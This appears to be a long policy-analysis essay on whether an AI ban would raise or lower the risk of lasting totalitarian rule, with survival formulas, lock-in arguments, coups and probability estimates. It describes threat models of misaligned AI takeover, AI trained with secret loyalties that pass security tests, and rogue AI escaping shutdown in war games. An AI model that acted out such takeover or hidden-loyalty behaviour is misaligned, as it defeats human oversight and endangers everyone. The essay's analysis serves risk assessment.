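| 1.4% (1 in 70) | 24% | 0.00006% |
| 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.07% | 93% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

A totalitarian regime as fragile as past ones has less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have even odds of lasting that long, its yearly chance of ending would have to be about twenty times lower, at 0.07%. For even odds of lasting a million years, that yearly chance would have to be below one in a million.

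A ruler could not achieve this by solving only some of his problems. Suppose that war, revolt and mild successors each account for a third of the one-in-70 risk. If he eliminated war and revolt, his regime would still have less than a 1% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Succession alone would be hard to solve. With a new leader every 25 years, a regime would go through about 40 handovers in 1,000 years, and it would have to pick a committed totalitarian more than 98% of the time to have even odds of surviving them all. If each leader ruled for 250 years, there would be about four handovers, and a success rate of 84% would be enough.

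The yearly chance need not stay constant, however. A regime might start out fragile and grow more secure. If its yearly chance of ending starts at *p*₀ and halves every *h* years, its chance of never ending is approximately

exp(−*p*₀*h* / ln 2).

If a regime's annual risk of ending started at one in 70 and halved every 20 years, the regime would have about a 66% chance of never ending. If halving took 50 years, the chance would be about 36%. These figures are idealised because no regime could keep halving its risk forever, but they show how much depends on the early decades.

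Averaging the possible yearly risks can also mislead. Suppose there is a 10% chance that new technology will cut a regime's yearly risk of ending to 0.01%, and a 90% chance that it will make no difference. The regime's chance of lasting 1,000 years is then about 9%, but averaging the two yearly risks first gives about one in 400,000. The long-run danger therefore depends mostly on whether stabilising technology is possible, and much less on how long past dictatorships lasted on average.

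### How AI could stabilise a regime

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider artificial general intelligence (AGI) the technology most likely to make such stability possible. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They do not assume superintelligence, and they suspect that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough.

AI could preserve a ruler's goals in much more detail than a constitution or a holy book can. Readers of the Bible can't ask the people who wrote it what they think about a new technology. A regime could store an AI that had studied the ruler's views, or perhaps a digital copy of his brain, and consult it whenever a new case came up. Ordinary error correction would protect the files. If each copy of the data had a 1% chance of corruption between checks, a majority of three independent copies would be wrong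 about once in 3,400 checks, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. If the regime kept copies on several continents, some would survive any local disaster.

AGI could also remove the need for human helpers, because loyal AI systems could do all the work of soldiers, police and clerks. Every past tyrant relied on such people, who might refuse an order. In South Korea in 2024, for example, some of the security forces hesitated to enforce martial law. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly argues that automated armies and bureaucracies would let leaders depend on a much smaller group of supporters and keep that group's values fixed.

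A regime might assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimate that in 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent as much computing power as a human brain uses, or possibly more. That is about $88,000 per person per year, which no government could afford for everyone. The price would have to fall by a factor of about 600 to match the $140 a year that Bostrom supposed for his Panopticon. At the historical rates Finnveden and colleagues cite, between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, that would take 11 to 36 years. They think a regime could probably manage with far less surveillance, because it would mainly have to stop people from building powerful weapons, starting a rival power or escaping into space.

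The hardest problem is drift. AI systems have to keep learning about the world, and what they learn might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest several protections:

- Engineers could often reset each system to a version they had already tested.
- For an important decision, the regime could start several fresh copies of the original AI, give them the evidence in different orders and have them debate the answer.
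- Copies that had learned less could supervise copies that had learned more, and report any that seemed to have changed.
- If an argument kept changing the systems' goals, the regime could stop exposing them to it. In the extreme case, it could halt philosophy and technology altogether.

The three authors are most confident about stability lasting millions of years on Earth, because a world government could survive stagnation. They are less sure that engineers could give an AI exactly the goals a ruler wanted, or that every source of drift has been identified. However, they think it more likely than not that an institution could eliminate drift that arose within it.

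Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could lock in a society's values for billions of years, but in the Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* he called this claim a weak point of his own case. No in-depth technical report supported it at the time. *AGI and Lock-in* fills much of that gap, but it addresses what is feasible rather than what is likely. It assumes an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, and it leaves open whether anyone would choose to build a system that they could never change. A dictator might prefer AI that obeyed his current wishes, and his wishes could change or his heirs could want something else. But he would not have to decide everything at once. He could secure his rule for a few decades first and extend that later, which could produce the falling yearly risk in the formula above.

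All of this depends on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. Finnveden and colleagues expect that if people fail to solve it and keep building more powerful systems, the result will probably be rule by misaligned AI. A solution would prevent that, but it could also give a tyrant AI systems that never disobey. A dominant regime would have an easier alignment problem than today's companies do. It could use slow, expensive methods and settle for human-level systems, because it could stop others from building more capable ones.

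### Evidence from weaker systems

No dictatorship has had AGI, but there is evidence about facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news reports of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of local police purchases. After unrest, police in the area bought more facial-recognition AI, mostly in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras.

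It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because police buy more of it where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest. Weather that usually led to unrest had a smaller effect where the police already had more of the technology. Facial recognition bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not have this effect, so the result probably does not just reflect richer or more modern cities. Police forces with more of the technology later hired fewer staff, and a larger share of their staff did skilled desk work.

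Police spending on repression also funded better technology. Within two years of winning its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, an AI firm was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary customers.

Beraja and colleagues measured local protests, demands and threats, not attempts to overthrow the government, and they do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. If Caplan is right that Soviet and Chinese totalitarianism ended because leaders lost faith, facial recognition mostly addresses unrest, which is a smaller danger to such regimes. The finding about police staffing is more relevant to whether totalitarian rule would last, because it suggests that even simple AI can replace some of the people a ruler depends on.

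More recent work disagrees about whether AI would help authoritarian rule last. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) concludes from earlier research that authoritarian rule lasts by combining subtle manipulation with targeted repression before opposition can grow. AI suits this approach because it can help officials predict whom to target. But *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the longer term, because AI systems can move across borders, governments cannot punish them as they punish people, and automation could leave many citizens unemployed and angry.

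A dictator could plausibly lose control of powerful AI, but this would not free his subjects if control passed to the AI. Angry citizens seriously threaten a regime while it needs them to work and needs other citizens to police them. If machines did both jobs, a strike would harm the ruler much less, and he would have fewer human soldiers who might change sides. Unemployment would therefore be most dangerous to him when AI had taken many people's jobs but he still relied on human troops.

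### What a ban would withhold

Supporters of a ban can therefore argue that it would make permanent tyranny harder to achieve, even if its enforcers abused their power. If the ban kept AI well below human level, a tyranny that grew out of its enforcement would still depend on human soldiers and mortal leaders. At the historical rate of one in 70 per year, such a regime would have even odds of ending within about 48 years.

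Whether a ban would deny a tyrant the AI needed to make their rule last depends on where the limit is. A ban on superintelligence alone could allow human-level AI, which Finnveden and colleagues think would be enough for lock-in. The MIRI treaty's limit on training compute is much stricter, whereas Plan A's rising ceiling would presumably allow human-level systems at some point. A stricter limit would withhold more of what a tyrant needs but require more intrusive enforcement.

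The enforcers might also exempt themselves. If a ruler captured the enforcement system and secretly kept advanced AI, the ban would stop his rivals from building anything to match it. That would be worse for everyone else than if several countries had the technology. Joint inspections by the United States and China would make such cheating harder, unless the two governments colluded. Some routes to permanent totalitarian rule, including world government and perhaps brain scanning, do not need advanced AI, although AI would probably speed up brain-scanning research.

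A temporary ban only postpones the danger, because a totalitarian government in power when the ban expired could then start building the AI it needed to entrench itself. Supporters of a ban can answer that the delay would still give people decades to remove that government, and that without a ban a tyrant might get the technology sooner.

The institutions enforcing an indefinite ban would also have to last. If an enforcement treaty had a one-in-70 chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 65% chance of surviving 30 years, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of surviving 1,000 years. A ban meant to last a millennium would need the same extraordinary stability that makes people fear a totalitarian regime. Finnveden and colleagues list a permanent ban on certain weapons of mass destruction among the goals that an AGI-based institution could enforce. An institution with such a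 narrow goal might leave people free in every other respect, but they would have to trust it never to expand its role, since they could not remove it. This problem is much smaller for a treaty like MIRI's, which is meant to be temporary.

### A catastrophe or a dark age

Whether a tyranny destroys humanity's potential depends on more than how long it lasts. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord counts a regime as an existential catastrophe if entering it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, so that when it ends, people are much more likely to fall into extinction or collapse than to recover. The regime need not be impossible to escape or last for millions of years. If it leaves humanity's chances intact, Ord calls it a dark age. 80,000 Hours quotes this test in its discussion of totalitarianism.

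By this test, a 1,000-year tyranny could be a dark age if people rebuilt free societies afterwards, while a 100-year tyranny could be an existential catastrophe if it ended in a war that nobody survived. A regime that lasted until some outside disaster destroyed humanity would also be an existential catastrophe. A natural disaster would probably not do that soon. Finnveden and colleagues cite Ord's estimate that natural existential risks come to about one in 10,000 this century. At that rate, humanity would have about a 99.9% chance of surviving natural risks through 1,000 years of tyranny.

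The condition a regime left the world in would matter much more. A regime that had only censored books and jailed its critics might leave behind people who could soon govern themselves. One that had spent centuries breeding obedience into the population, as Caplan imagines, might do damage that lasted after its fall. Recovery would be much less likely if a dictator gave an AI permanent control, because the AI would stay in control after he died.

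Ord thinks it unclear whether Hitler or Stalin aimed to rule the world or had the means to build truly lasting regimes. He expects technology to give rulers better tools for finding dissent, but he notes that rebels also have encrypted messages and the internet, so the balance could go either way. 80,000 Hours says that most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be truly perpetual. A totalitarian takeover would therefore be more likely to lead to a dark age than to permanent rule, although a dark age could still involve enormous suffering.

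### Whether an AI catastrophe would be permanent

Human extinction is irreversible, but loss of control to AI might not be. An AI system might seize some data centres, or even the government of one country, and people might later defeat it. A temporary loss of control would not count as an AI catastrophe, so anyone estimating the risk has to ask how often an AI takeover would be permanent, as they would with a dictatorship.

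An AI government would probably be harder to outlast than a human one. The systems would not age, they could copy themselves, and they would not need human soldiers. They could also use resets, backups and mutual supervision to keep their goals from drifting. Even if their goals did drift, people could not count on benefiting. Khrushchev and Deng, being human, could see that people elsewhere lived better, and they had some reason to want that for their own countries. A misaligned AI might have no comparable sympathy with the people it ruled.

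Some AI takeovers might fail, because early AI systems might depend on power stations and chip factories that people still ran, or because several AI systems with different goals might fight one another. People would then have a chance to regain control, though a conflict between powerful AI systems could also kill them.

Humanity might instead lose control to AI gradually, without a takeover. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which governments lose the ability to plan for the long term, while AI systems that allocate resources keep following values that people gave them decades earlier. People could reverse the early stages by taking decisions back from the systems. The loss would become permanent once people could neither run the economy without the systems nor force a change in them, and it might be hard to tell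 when that had happened. Ord's test would apply here as it does to a tyranny. A long period of AI control would be a dark age if humanity later recovered its prospects, but an existential catastrophe if the systems closed off almost all of humanity's potential, even if everyone was still alive.

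## The risk of totalitarian rule without a ban

An AI ban is answerable only for the totalitarian risk it adds, which is the chance of lock-in with a ban minus the chance without one. Let *b* be the chance without a ban. Suppose that a ban removes a fraction *r* of that risk, by keeping powerful AI from would-be tyrants, and that its enforcement adds a new risk *a*. If these probabilities are small, the difference is approximately

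*a* − *rb*.

For example, suppose *b* is 5% and *a* is 2%. A ban that removed 20% of the existing risk would raise the chance of lock-in by one percentage point, but a ban that removed 60% would lower it by one point. The second ban involves no tradeoff, because it reduces both dangers.

An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would also make tyranny impossible. Suppose that without a ban there is a 30% chance of such a catastrophe, and that 5% of the futures that escape it end in lock-in. The overall chance of lock-in is then 3.5%. A ban that prevented every AI catastrophe and did nothing else would raise it to 5%, because humanity would survive in more futures. That increase should not count against the ban, so *a* and *b* here refer only to futures without an AI catastrophe.

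### Coups with few human helpers

People who seize power by force have always needed help from soldiers who obey them and officials who keep the state running. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more broadly capable than humans would remove this need, so that a very small group, or even one person, could take over an established democracy.

A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obeyed only him. The head of an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to him and sell them to the army. Military robots trained this way might pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army deployed them. Senior people in a company or government might also keep exclusive access to an AI far better than humans at designing weapons, planning, persuasion and hacking, and use it to build up power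 until they could stage a coup.

Kokotajlo compares superintelligence with nuclear weapons in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July 2026. A president can't do much with a nuclear arsenal against political opponents at home, but he could use superintelligence against them very effectively. Kokotajlo also worries that a company could swing elections by subtly biasing its chatbot without anyone noticing. And if AI took most jobs, governments would depend less on their citizens and have less reason to care about them.

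No one has yet carried out a coup like this, and the argument depends on armies and governments handing much of their work to AI. A leader who openly replaced his army with robots would give his opponents time to object. If the robots had secret loyalties, opponents would have no such warning, because the replacement would look like ordinary modernisation.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend auditing AI systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most capable systems, and buying AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. None of these measures requires a ban. If they worked, *b* would be smaller and there would be less totalitarian risk for a ban to remove. A ban that still allowed human-level AI might not remove much of this risk.

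### A winner of the AI race

A coup in one country would amount to totalitarian lock-in only if its leaders could also dominate the rest of the world. They might be able to if their country had already won the race to build advanced AI.

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander argues that if AI doesn't take over, the race will by default end with one company winning. That company might win the market for all the work people now do for pay, the way Google won internet search. It could then use the income to control more and more of the world's capital.

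The company's home government would probably step in at some point. In one branch of the AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast, the company gradually merges with the most ruthless parts of the government, and the two share the gains. Alexander adds that the government might instead seize the company, or the company might overthrow the government. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A argues that the plan overlooks a simple government takeover, since American law already provides ways to do it and a presidential candidate could win votes by promising to take over unpopular AI companies.

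How far ahead the winner gets depends on whether there is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next. Kokotajlo says that a six-month lead matters little at an ordinary pace of research, but could become an enormous gap in ability during an intelligence explosion. If all the leading companies were in one country, that country might be able to destroy its competitors. It would also have a reason to act quickly, because its lead might not last.

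Differences in economic growth could have a similar effect. *Introducing Plan A* gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. If the two economies started at the same size, America's would be about nine times as large as China's after ten years, since (2.5/2)^10 is about 9.3.

So far the race has been much closer than this. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, estimates that the best American systems are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Chinese companies have kept up partly by training on the outputs of American models. That is some evidence for Caplan's view that breakthroughs spread before anyone can use them to rule the world. But it comes from a period when people still directed most AI research, so it may be weak evidence about a race between automated laboratories.

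### An authoritarian state in the lead

A government that already represses its citizens could misuse advanced AI without a coup. Anthropic warns that powerful AI may remove such a government's need for human enforcers. The company points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring to repress people on a scale officials could not have managed alone. China has also exported this technology to other autocracies.

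Anthropic describes two possible versions of 2028. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports, stopped Chinese companies from copying American models and sped up the use of AI in democracies. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, so China can't match the newest ones until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use that time to set the rules for AI.

In the other version, Washington leaves the loopholes open or weakens its controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and China deploys them faster in its army, economy and security services. Chinese companies also sell cheap AI services around the world, which gives Beijing influence over the countries that rely on them.

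Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that is right, China is unlikely to lead soon unless it can get foreign chips. Even the worse scenario falls well short of totalitarian lock-in, because the United States and its allies still have advanced AI and remain independent. Strengthened authoritarian rule would become permanent rule over the world only after a further step, such as China gaining a decisive lead.

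The paper also contains little about how people might abuse power in the country that wins. In its better scenario, a few American companies have all the most capable systems, the kind of exclusive access that worries Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. Anthropic is one of those companies and would gain commercially if its Chinese competitors fell behind. The argument for a democratic lead would be stronger with an explanation of how citizens would keep control of the companies and officials who held that lead.

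A ban that both the United States and China obeyed would limit what either could do with AI. But if only the United States stopped, a ban would help bring about the scenario Anthropic fears. The company thinks talks with China on AI safety would go best if the United States were far ahead. Kokotajlo agrees that a country falling behind has more reason to accept a deal, but the country in front then has less reason to offer one.

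### A crackdown after a disaster

Governments that reject a ban now might impose a harsher one in a panic after a serious AI accident. Bostrom raised the same worry about surveillance systems built in a crisis. An early ban should therefore be compared with a future in which governments may still impose one later.

Kokotajlo's group has run about 100 war games in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. Most begin a few months before AI takes over AI research. According to 80,000 Hours, the players often agreed to a worldwide shutdown, though not in most games. When they did, it was generally too late, because a superintelligent AI had already gone rogue.

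About four games ended in much the same way, after governments had shut most of the world's data centres. Police were chasing a rogue AI as it moved from one group of laptops to another, while the United States, China or both ran secret AI projects on smuggled chips. The police would have had a reason to search private computers, and advocates of an early ban hope to avoid such searches. The secret projects would also have left governments with more advanced AI than their citizens had.

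We can't infer from these games how likely such a crackdown is, because the players started from a situation designed by people who expect an intelligence explosion, and none of them faced a real electorate. But the games do show that players who had rejected strict controls could change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo says something similar happened when the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation, ordered a halt to the deployment of a Claude model over fears that users could get around its safeguards.

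### How Plan A would spread power

Plan A is a managed slowdown rather than a permanent ban, but the case for it is the most detailed argument that restricting AI could make tyranny less likely. The present race involves one or two countries with about three large laboratories each. Alexander says that under Plan A, three to five countries and 10 to 15 companies would all have AI of about the same quality.

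This is supposed to happen because the plan forbids intelligence explosions. The leaders would have to stop at a shared ceiling, and companies behind them would have time to reach it. The plan's publication rule would let those companies copy the leaders' methods. Legislatures would have years to pass laws protecting their own powers before the next increase in AI abilities.

Publication would also make secret loyalties harder to hide. Kokotajlo compares it to the list of ingredients on food, which lets buyers check a company's claims. He doesn't want to rely on government inspectors alone, because the government might abuse its power. A president could secretly order a company to make its AI loyal to him in a constitutional crisis, and inspectors who worked for him might keep quiet. If the training records were public, rival companies and outside experts could look for evidence of this.

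Plan A has several other measures to spread power. Governments would limit the growth of computing power and robots to one doubling a year and pay citizens from the proceeds, so people without jobs would still have some economic power. Voters would have honest AI advisers to help them judge politicians and notice threats to their rights. The United States and China could also agree to limit the use of AI for political persuasion.

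The last stage of the plan is more worrying. According to *Introducing Plan A*, once people were very certain that AI systems shared their aims, perhaps around 2040, they would give those systems control of nuclear weapons and the power to block coups. Elected leaders would still decide ordinary policy. The arrangement would protect well against a human dictator if the systems worked as intended, but if they didn't, people might be unable to take that power back.

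### Kokotajlo's defence

The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, raised the main objection with Kokotajlo. Under Plan A, the American and Chinese governments would decide which algorithms were safe and how much computing power companies could use for each purpose. A president who wanted to be a dictator could abuse that authority. She suggested this might be a big drawback for anyone who thought AI would be fairly easy to control.

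Kokotajlo replied, "That seems totally false to me." He argued that even someone with no fear of losing control of AI should support Plan A, because a dictator would need a large lead and a way to keep his plans secret, and Plan A would prevent both.

Much of this reply is about *rb*, the existing risk that Plan A would remove, but Rodriguez had asked about *a*, the risk that the plan's new powers would add. Both could be large. Kokotajlo does not claim that the plan is sufficient. When Rodriguez asked whether public scrutiny would be enough to stop a president who wanted to be a dictator, Kokotajlo said it wouldn't. He expects power to be less concentrated under Plan A than under the other plans his group has considered, but not necessarily less than it is today.

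He also recalled a war game in which people aligned AI but the American president became a dictator. The president then made a deal with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to divide the world between them. European governments and many Americans tried to stop them, without much success.

A reader replying to a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan argues more broadly that any plan for avoiding both AI catastrophe and concentrated power has a similar version in which the people who carry it out also take power for themselves. In the reader's view, those people would prefer that version, so something would have to stop them from choosing it. The reader thinks only a complete shutdown of AI development avoids this problem.

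Kokotajlo answers that some concentrations of power are much worse than others, and that a group of governments that includes real democracies would be far less dangerous than one global dictator. He admits that advanced AI tends to concentrate power and that this will be hard to resist. He also grants that a complete shutdown might prevent dictatorship better than Plan A. This supports the case for an AI ban if the ban lasts and applies to governments too.

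### Open competition as a check

Opponents of a ban can agree that a monopoly on advanced AI would be dangerous but argue that governments should not be the ones to prevent it. In their view, the best protection is for many people to have powerful AI, because a ruler can use AI to dominate others only if his is much better than theirs. Companies, cities, opposition parties and small countries with comparable systems can use them to defend their computers, expose propaganda and organise resistance.

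Open-weight models are especially useful for preventing concentrated power, because nobody can cut off access to them centrally. CFG, a European think tank, says that they help with this, but that societies need strong defences against their misuse.

An AI ban could weaken this protection. If only licensed data centres may run advanced AI, governments will decide who can use it. If they exempted themselves, the state would have much better AI than its citizens. Without a ban, a company that manipulated its customers could lose them to a competitor, but under licensing the competitor might need permission from the government that benefited from the manipulation.

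Kokotajlo makes an argument about lie detectors that an opponent of an AI ban could also make about AI. If the United States and China banned lie detectors, a secret military project might build them anyway, and people in power could then use them to find whistleblowers without facing a test themselves. He would rather have many companies in many countries make them, so that voters could demand that politicians take the tests.

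Competition could extend beyond American and Chinese companies. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* argues that other countries could build competitive models by pooling their computing power, though they would probably need much more investment to keep up. It finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

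The main difficulty is that competition may not stay open. Alexander doubts that open releases will survive rising costs because he supposes that the cost of a model will go from more than $100 million for a recent open-weight one to $10 billion by 2030. Even the critic who defends open models most strongly in the debate over Plan A thinks governments will probably ban them, although he wants people to fight a ban.

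Open weights also don't equalise computing power. A government with 1,000 times as many chips as an opposition party can run far more copies of the same model, and it can run more experiments to discover better ones. Competition can act as a check only if somebody keeps chips and research reasonably well spread, which may require the kind of regulation that supporters of open competition distrust.

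Another danger of open models is that terrorists could use them to design a pandemic. A commenter in the same debate expects this to happen without a ban on open weights. Kokotajlo thinks it would probably happen eventually, but that better defences might prevent the worst outcomes. He says Plan A would still work reasonably well without its ban on open-weight models. If he is right, a slowdown could keep much of the protection open models give, as long as they stayed below the shared ceiling.

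A ban might likewise preserve a rough balance of power if governments had to stay below the same limit as their citizens.

### When one side cheats

Democracies might also be worse at cheating on a ban. Journalists, courts and whistleblowers could expose a secret American project, while a Chinese one would be easier to hide. An authoritarian state that kept building AI could gain an advantage over countries that obeyed the ban.

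Kokotajlo thinks a complete shutdown is more vulnerable to secret projects than Plan A. Under Plan A, the open projects keep improving and can try to stay ahead of any secret one. A shutdown would stop the open projects, and a large secret project might eventually build something dangerous. But he notes that a secret project would probably take many of its ideas from the open ones, so a shutdown would slow it too.

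Plan A also has drawbacks for democracies. If American companies published their research, China could catch up on algorithms, which Kokotajlo calls a serious concession. In return, the deal would preserve an American advantage in computing power. Each country would also be able to cripple the other's computing. A critic of the plan points out that if the Chinese economy depended less on AI chips than the American one, China might gain by triggering the destruction of both countries' chips.

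A restriction could also collapse without anyone cheating. Alexander points out that nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted for decades, though the last one expired in 2026, and that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years. If companies kept adding chips during a slowdown and it then collapsed, they might resume the race with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. To prevent this, Plan A calls for destroying data centres built after the deal. Some could be in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could disable them without starting a war.

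If these precautions failed, a ban could make *r* negative by increasing the risk of tyranny from the AI race, even if every inspector behaved perfectly.

### What each side would have to show

The difference is positive only if *a* is greater than *rb*. Evidence that inspectors might spy on people or persecute dissidents is relevant but not enough to show this. Critics of a ban also need a plausible account of how that abuse would lead to worldwide rule that nobody could end, including how the rulers would get any advanced AI they needed. They would then have to show that tyranny is unlikely without a ban, or that a ban would do little to prevent it. Their case is strongest against a ban that permits human-level AI but lets only governments decide who may use it, because such a ban would leave the means for a coup in place and create a new way to control those means.

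Supporters who claim that a ban would lower the overall risk of totalitarian rule would have to show that much of the existing risk comes from AI above the legal limit, that armies and intelligence agencies would obey that limit, and that both the United States and China would keep to it. If the ban were temporary, people would need to use the time to build protections against dictatorship that would still work after it ended.

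A stricter limit would probably increase both *r* and *a*. If *b* were 5%, raising *r* from 20% to 60% would remove two percentage points of risk, which would justify up to two extra points of danger from enforcement. If *b* were 1%, the same change would justify at most 0.4 points. On these grounds alone, someone who expects free countries to survive the AI race should accept much less enforcement risk than someone who expects the race to end in dictatorship.

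## Probability estimates for each outcome

Dozens of people have estimated the probability of AI catastrophe, but the best-known estimates for lasting totalitarian rule come from two sources, Caplan and 80,000 Hours. Neither estimated how an AI ban would change the probability of such rule.

### Caplan's figures

In his chapter of the collection edited by Bostrom and Ćirković, Caplan gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for 1,000 years or more. He adjusts this figure for four possible developments:

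- If genetic screening for personality traits becomes cheap and accurate, and parents stay free to decide how to use it, the probability falls to 3%.
- If governments extensively regulate the same technology, it rises to 10%.
- If the number of independent countries does not decrease over the 1,000 years, it falls to 0.1%.
- If the number of countries falls to one, it rises to 25%.

Caplan admitted that this was guesswork, but he gave numbers because calling two risks "serious" doesn't show which is greater. He was thinking mainly about risks other than AI. In an August 2008 Econlib post, he wrote that nuclear war was the only threat in the collection that gave him pause, and that he had never lost sleep over the idea that campaigns against global warming or asteroids might end in totalitarianism.

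The figures for the number of countries matter most for a ban. The 250-fold gap between 0.1% and 25% only partly measures how dangerous unification is, because some of it is true by definition. A single government can hardly rule the world while as many independent countries exist as today, so assuming that the number doesn't fall excludes most of the ways a global totalitarian government could arise. Conquest also complicates the comparison. If a totalitarian state conquered every other country, the number would fall to one, but the tyranny would have caused the unification.

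Caplan's estimates also fit poorly with his view that a world government is likely to emerge over a few centuries. If the risk is 25% when only one country is left, and 5% overall, the chance of ending up with one country can be at most 20%, since 20% of 25% is 5%. But if "likely" means at least 50%, his overall figure should be at least 12.5%. He may have expected a loose world government under which countries still formally existed, but then the number of countries would be a poor guide to the risk.

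### Whether a treaty would count as unification

A treaty among sovereign states need not reduce the number of countries. Members of the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would keep their own governments, so Caplan's condition for the 0.1% figure would still hold as long as the treaty worked as written.

A powerful enforcement agency might still have much the same effect as unification. Caplan already saw the European Union as partly unified, although its members were separate countries. He wants governments to compete because they treat people better when people and capital can leave, and because it is easier to learn which policies work when countries try different ones. An agency that only tracked chips would preserve both benefits.

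The agency would come much closer to ending its members' independence if it had armed forces that none of them could resist, if no country could withdraw, or if it controlled each country's computing power after most work had come to depend on AI. In the last case, a government that disobeyed could lose its banks and hospitals, so it would have little real independence.

Suppose *s* is the chance that an enforcement agency eventually becomes a world government in all but name. Caplan's figures then give a risk of

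0.1% × (1 − *s*) + 25% × *s*.

The risk is about 0.6% if *s* is 2%, and about 2.6% if *s* is 10%. Nearly all of this risk comes from the chance that the agency turns into a government, which Caplan doesn't estimate. He also gives no figure for a world run by two or three blocs, which might describe joint American and Chinese enforcement better than either of his extremes.

### 80,000 Hours' estimate

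The careers organisation's current profile, by Stephen Clare (2024), puts the risk far lower. 80,000 Hours multiplies three guesses about roughly the next century:

- a 25% chance that future technologies, particularly AI, make it technically possible for a ruler to entrench himself
- a 25% chance that some leader or group tries
- a 5% chance that they gain a decisive advantage over their rivals and succeed

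80,000 Hours puts the risk of totalitarian lock-in at 0.3%, or about 1 in 330, but says it is very unsure of all three inputs to that estimate. An older version of its profile called the risk "much lower" than Caplan's 5% because most long-lasting totalitarianism would not be perpetual. That is not a reason to reject Caplan's figure, because he required a regime to last only 1,000 years.

An earlier version of Clare's calculation multiplied 10%, 3% and 1%, which gives about 1 in 30,000. 80,000 Hours revised the article after feedback from readers, and the current estimate is about a hundred times higher. *Why Orwell would hate AI*, which 80,000 Hours published in August 2024, puts the chance at "much less than 1%".

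Modest changes to the inputs still make a large difference to the total. Someone who expects AGI this century and accepts Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's argument that AGI would make lock-in feasible might raise the first input to 80%, which would bring the total to 1%. Doubling all three inputs would bring it to 2.5%. The 5% input is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so the low total doesn't show that resistance is unnecessary.

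The calculation's main shortcoming for assessing an AI ban is that it lumps all the routes to lock-in together. It does not separately estimate the probability that strong international institutions are captured, which is the route a ban might open.

### Other forecasts about political power

Other numerical estimates of lock-in are hard to find. Michael Aird's public database of existential risk estimates, last updated in May 2020 (Aird 2020), lists figures for AI, pandemics, nuclear war, nanotechnology and exploding stars, but none for totalitarian rule. One of the reports it covers, by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong, gives numbers for most risks but treats the chance of irreversible disaster from bad global governance as impossible to quantify.

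Two large surveys in 2026 asked about related outcomes. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) between 19 May and 10 June. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, now count as authoritarian, and the median expert expects about the same number in 2040. If AI progress is rapid, however, the median expert gives roughly a 25% chance that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by then.

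The forecast is evidence that fast AI progress could endanger democracy even without a ban. But it concerns authoritarian rule in a few separate countries, which is well short of totalitarian lock-in.

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from the centralisation of power above 10%, even if governments and companies took pragmatic measures. The estimates cover the next five years (University of Queensland, 2026).

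That estimate covers a much broader event than Caplan's far lower one, so the two are not directly comparable. The severity scale that MIT FutureTech published for the study puts "authoritarian lock-in" at the same level as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. A monopoly that caused a financial crash could therefore reach that level without any loss of political freedom.

### Estimates of AI catastrophe

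In 2020 Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at about 1 in 10 over the following century. In an interview that Aird quotes, he gave a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity in that time, and an 80% chance that they would then stay in charge of their future. Half of the remaining 20% gives 10%. Ord meant the number to show the right order of magnitude. His estimate covers existential catastrophe by 2120, including futures in which people survive without control of their future, though later writers sometimes quote his figures as chances of extinction by 2100.

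The Forecasting Research Institute published the results of its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in July 2023. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, so a takeover that left billions of people alive but powerless would not count. Scott Alexander, who explained this definition on his blog Astral Codex Ten, had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%.

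Part of the gap came from disagreement about how soon powerful AI would arrive. When asked to assume that AGI or something similarly transformative would exist by 2070, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimates. They have a good record on questions that resolve within a few years, but nobody has been able to test them on questions about 2100.

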